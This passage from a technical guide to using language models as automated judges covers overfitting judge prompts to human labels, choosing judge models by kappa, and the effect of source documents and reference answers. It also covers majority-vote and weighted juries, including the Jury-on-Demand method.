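A developer can also revise a prompt until the judge's scores match a set of human labels. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, did this for a judge of faithfulness to input data. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. Some of the facts were deliberately false. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, to 2013, and a faithful sentence had to repeat the wrong date.

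The team labelled 540 sentences by hand and repeatedly revised the prompt for the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They then froze the prompt, labelled 108 new sentences, and tested five judges on both sets. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between two scores more than small ones.

| Judge | 540 tuning cases | 108 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
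| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kappa fell sharply only for DeepSeek, the judge for which the team had tuned the prompt. Some prompt revisions state a general rule, such as giving a low score to a sentence in the wrong language, while others only correct one model's mistakes on particular examples. Both kinds raise agreement on the tuning cases, but only the general rules will help with new sentences.

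Luck can produce the same effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that would each match people on 55% of sentences in the long run. On a sample of 540 sentences, a few will reach 57% or 58% by chance, and the developer will choose one of those. Testing the chosen prompt on held-out cases removes this advantage, as long as the developer doesn't then revise the prompt to suit those cases. The EvalAssist practitioners had no held-out test.

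The held-out set has only 108 cases, however. DeepSeek matched the human score exactly in 54.8% of the tuning cases and 48.1% of the held-out ones, but the second figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop in kappa is harder to attribute to chance. Each sentence had only one human label, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, though they could check facts in it because it resembles Czech and Slovak.

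Relying on DeepSeek would have changed the study's main conclusion. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. On a five-point scale, Kimi rated sentences based on false facts only 0.049 points less faithful than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek rated them 0.177 points less faithful. This problem was not apparent from the tuning cases, where DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human score 81% of the time.

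Including in the prompt whether each input was true, false or fictional did not help DeepSeek either. Its kappa on the tuning cases fell from 0.592 to 0.499, while Kimi's barely changed.

### Choosing a model

The NVIDIA study by Han and colleagues suggests a way to choose among candidate judges. Like the three experts, each of its 54 models graded answers against a reference answer. Each model graded every answer twice, swapping the order of the two texts, and the team averaged the scores. The models then had to pass two tests.

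The first required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models passed. Because a model can correlate well with people while always scoring too low, the second test used kappa. It compared the model's average kappa with the three experts to the experts' average kappa with one another:

z = (model's average kappa − experts' average kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the experts' kappas

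Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1. Twenty-three models met this standard, and four more had a z above 1. GPT-4o passed the first test, with a correlation of 0.818, but failed the second, with a kappa of 0.728. Mistral NeMo, which has only 12 billion parameters, passed both, with a kappa of 0.774.

The line between passing and failing is imprecise, because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts and some published z-scores don't follow from the formula. For example, Qwen3 30B has a z of −0.04, although its kappa of 0.780 is clearly below the experts' 0.801. Qwen2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. A developer would do better to compare the kappas directly and treat small differences as ties.

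The ranking is also based on correctness against a reference answer, not faithfulness to a source. A model that compares two short answers well may be worse at searching a long article for evidence.

A judge's quality can vary greatly from one task to another. Gemma 3 27B had one of the highest kappas in the NVIDIA study, at 0.812. But in *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), its scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.12 with human labels for whether web passages were relevant to Bing searches, compared with 0.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even within one task, the best model can depend on the prompt and scale. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, and ninth in two others.

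### Source documents and reference answers

For faithfulness, giving a judge the source documents can matter much more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges check 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The ranges were this narrow even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

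This is expected, since nobody can check faithfulness to a document without reading it. The effect of a reference answer is less obvious. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 632 sentences from news summaries, with and without the article and a human-written summary of it.

| Material shown with the summary | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
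| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article undid most of the article's benefit, because the judge flagged many more correct sentences as unfaithful. This probably happened because a reference is only one of many good summaries. For example, the reference for the Mill Street library notice might mention only the closing date, the roof and the reopening. If a new summary tells members to return books at the town hall, it is faithful to the notice, but a judge that relies on the reference will flag that statement as unsupported.

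Reference answers helped when each question had a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with only the question and answer, 85.2% with the background text added, and 91.9% with the reference answer instead of the background text. Part of the last gain, from 85.2% to 91.9%, is automatic because a correct answer repeats the reference. The share of hallucinated answers the judge caught, which is a fairer comparison, rose only from 85.0% to 88.2%.

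Repeated runs gave nearly the same results in both experiments, but each experiment used only one judge and one dataset. A developer who has reference summaries should still test the judge without them before adding them to the prompt.

The judge may not need the whole source. On answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It caught 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error it reported was more useful. This cut false alarms to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered the share of errors caught by only half a percentage point.

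Extra material helps only if it is relevant to the text being checked. FaithJudge's annotated examples are relevant because they concern the same article. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a document belonging to another question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even the right document may help little if it is long. On one set of summaries of long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

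### When a jury helps

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Take three judges that are each right about 80% of texts. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and two of the judges are a waste of money. Real juries fall between these cases. Suppose all three judges fail on the same 10% of texts, perhaps because these contain a subtle omission, and make their other mistakes independently. Each judge is then right on 8/9 of the remaining texts, and the jury's accuracy is:

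0.9 × ((8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9)) = 86.9%

Adding more judges of this kind can bring the jury closer to 90% but never above it.

The same applies to scores. If three judges have independent random errors of one point, their average has a typical error of about 0.58 points (1 ÷ √3). If all three also score a point too high, the average will be a point too high.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results fit this reasoning. Juries of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced average bias by 37% on sentiment and 35% on toxicity. When the three models shared a prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

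Single judges already agreed closely with people on these tasks. A jury helps less when judges agree with one another but not with people, as in the Italian editorial study.

### Choosing a jury for each text

An ordinary jury uses the same judges for every text. Li and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, developed a method called Jury-on-Demand, which selects judges from a pool of ten according to the text. It works as follows:

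1. All ten judges score a collection of texts that already have human scores. The researchers mark each judge's score as reliable if it is close enough to the human one.
2. For each judge and criterion, they train a small statistical model to predict from the text whether the judge will be reliable. It uses features such as length, vocabulary, readability and topic.
3. For a new text, the program selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability. The number of judges is fixed in advance for each task.
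4. The program averages their scores, giving more weight to the judges it predicts will be more reliable.

For example, suppose three selected judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and give a summary scores of 4, 5 and 2:

jury score = (0.8 × 4 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 3.85

A plain average would be 3.67.

The table shows how well the method and a fixed jury agree with human scores of summaries, measured by Kendall's tau. Completeness is whether a summary includes all the critical information. The training data for completeness included other summaries from the same three datasets. For faithfulness, Li and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained the method on the others and tested it on the one left out.

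| Criterion | Dataset | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | SummEval | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | UniSumEval (nine subject areas) | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Completeness | TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Faithfulness, new dataset | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness, new dataset | DialSummEval (message conversations) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness, new dataset | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 |
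| Faithfulness, new dataset | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The largest gain, on SummEval's completeness, is the least convincing. SummEval has no human ratings of completeness, so Li and colleagues created scores by deleting sentences from reference summaries and scoring summaries lower the more sentences they deleted. These scores therefore depend heavily on length, which is one of the features used to select the judges. Without the length and word-count features, tau on this dataset fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The small loss on TL;DR could be due to chance.

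On SummEval's faithfulness ratings, the trained jury did worse than either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-OSS-120B alone, each of which reached 0.68. The method had learned when to trust each judge from three other datasets, and what it learned did not transfer to SummEval. On the other three datasets, the trained jury slightly outperformed the best single judge.

Selecting judges also can't help much when every judge in the pool does poorly. All of the judges, and the jury, were worse at checking the faithfulness of longer RAG answers. Long answers were more often partly unfaithful, and those are harder to grade than answers that are entirely right or badly wrong.

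On those RAG answers, giving each judge one fixed weight for every text achieved most of the jury's gain over a plain average. The plain average of all ten judges had a tau of 0.58, and the best single judge reached 0.63. When Li and colleagues used the human scores to set fixed weights, tau rose to 0.65. Choosing and weighting the judges separately for each text raised it to 0.68. Both methods need human-scored texts, and the completeness test used about 2,500 for training. A developer with that many could try fixed weights first, then check on held-out texts whether choosing a jury for each text improves agreement enough to justify the extra work.
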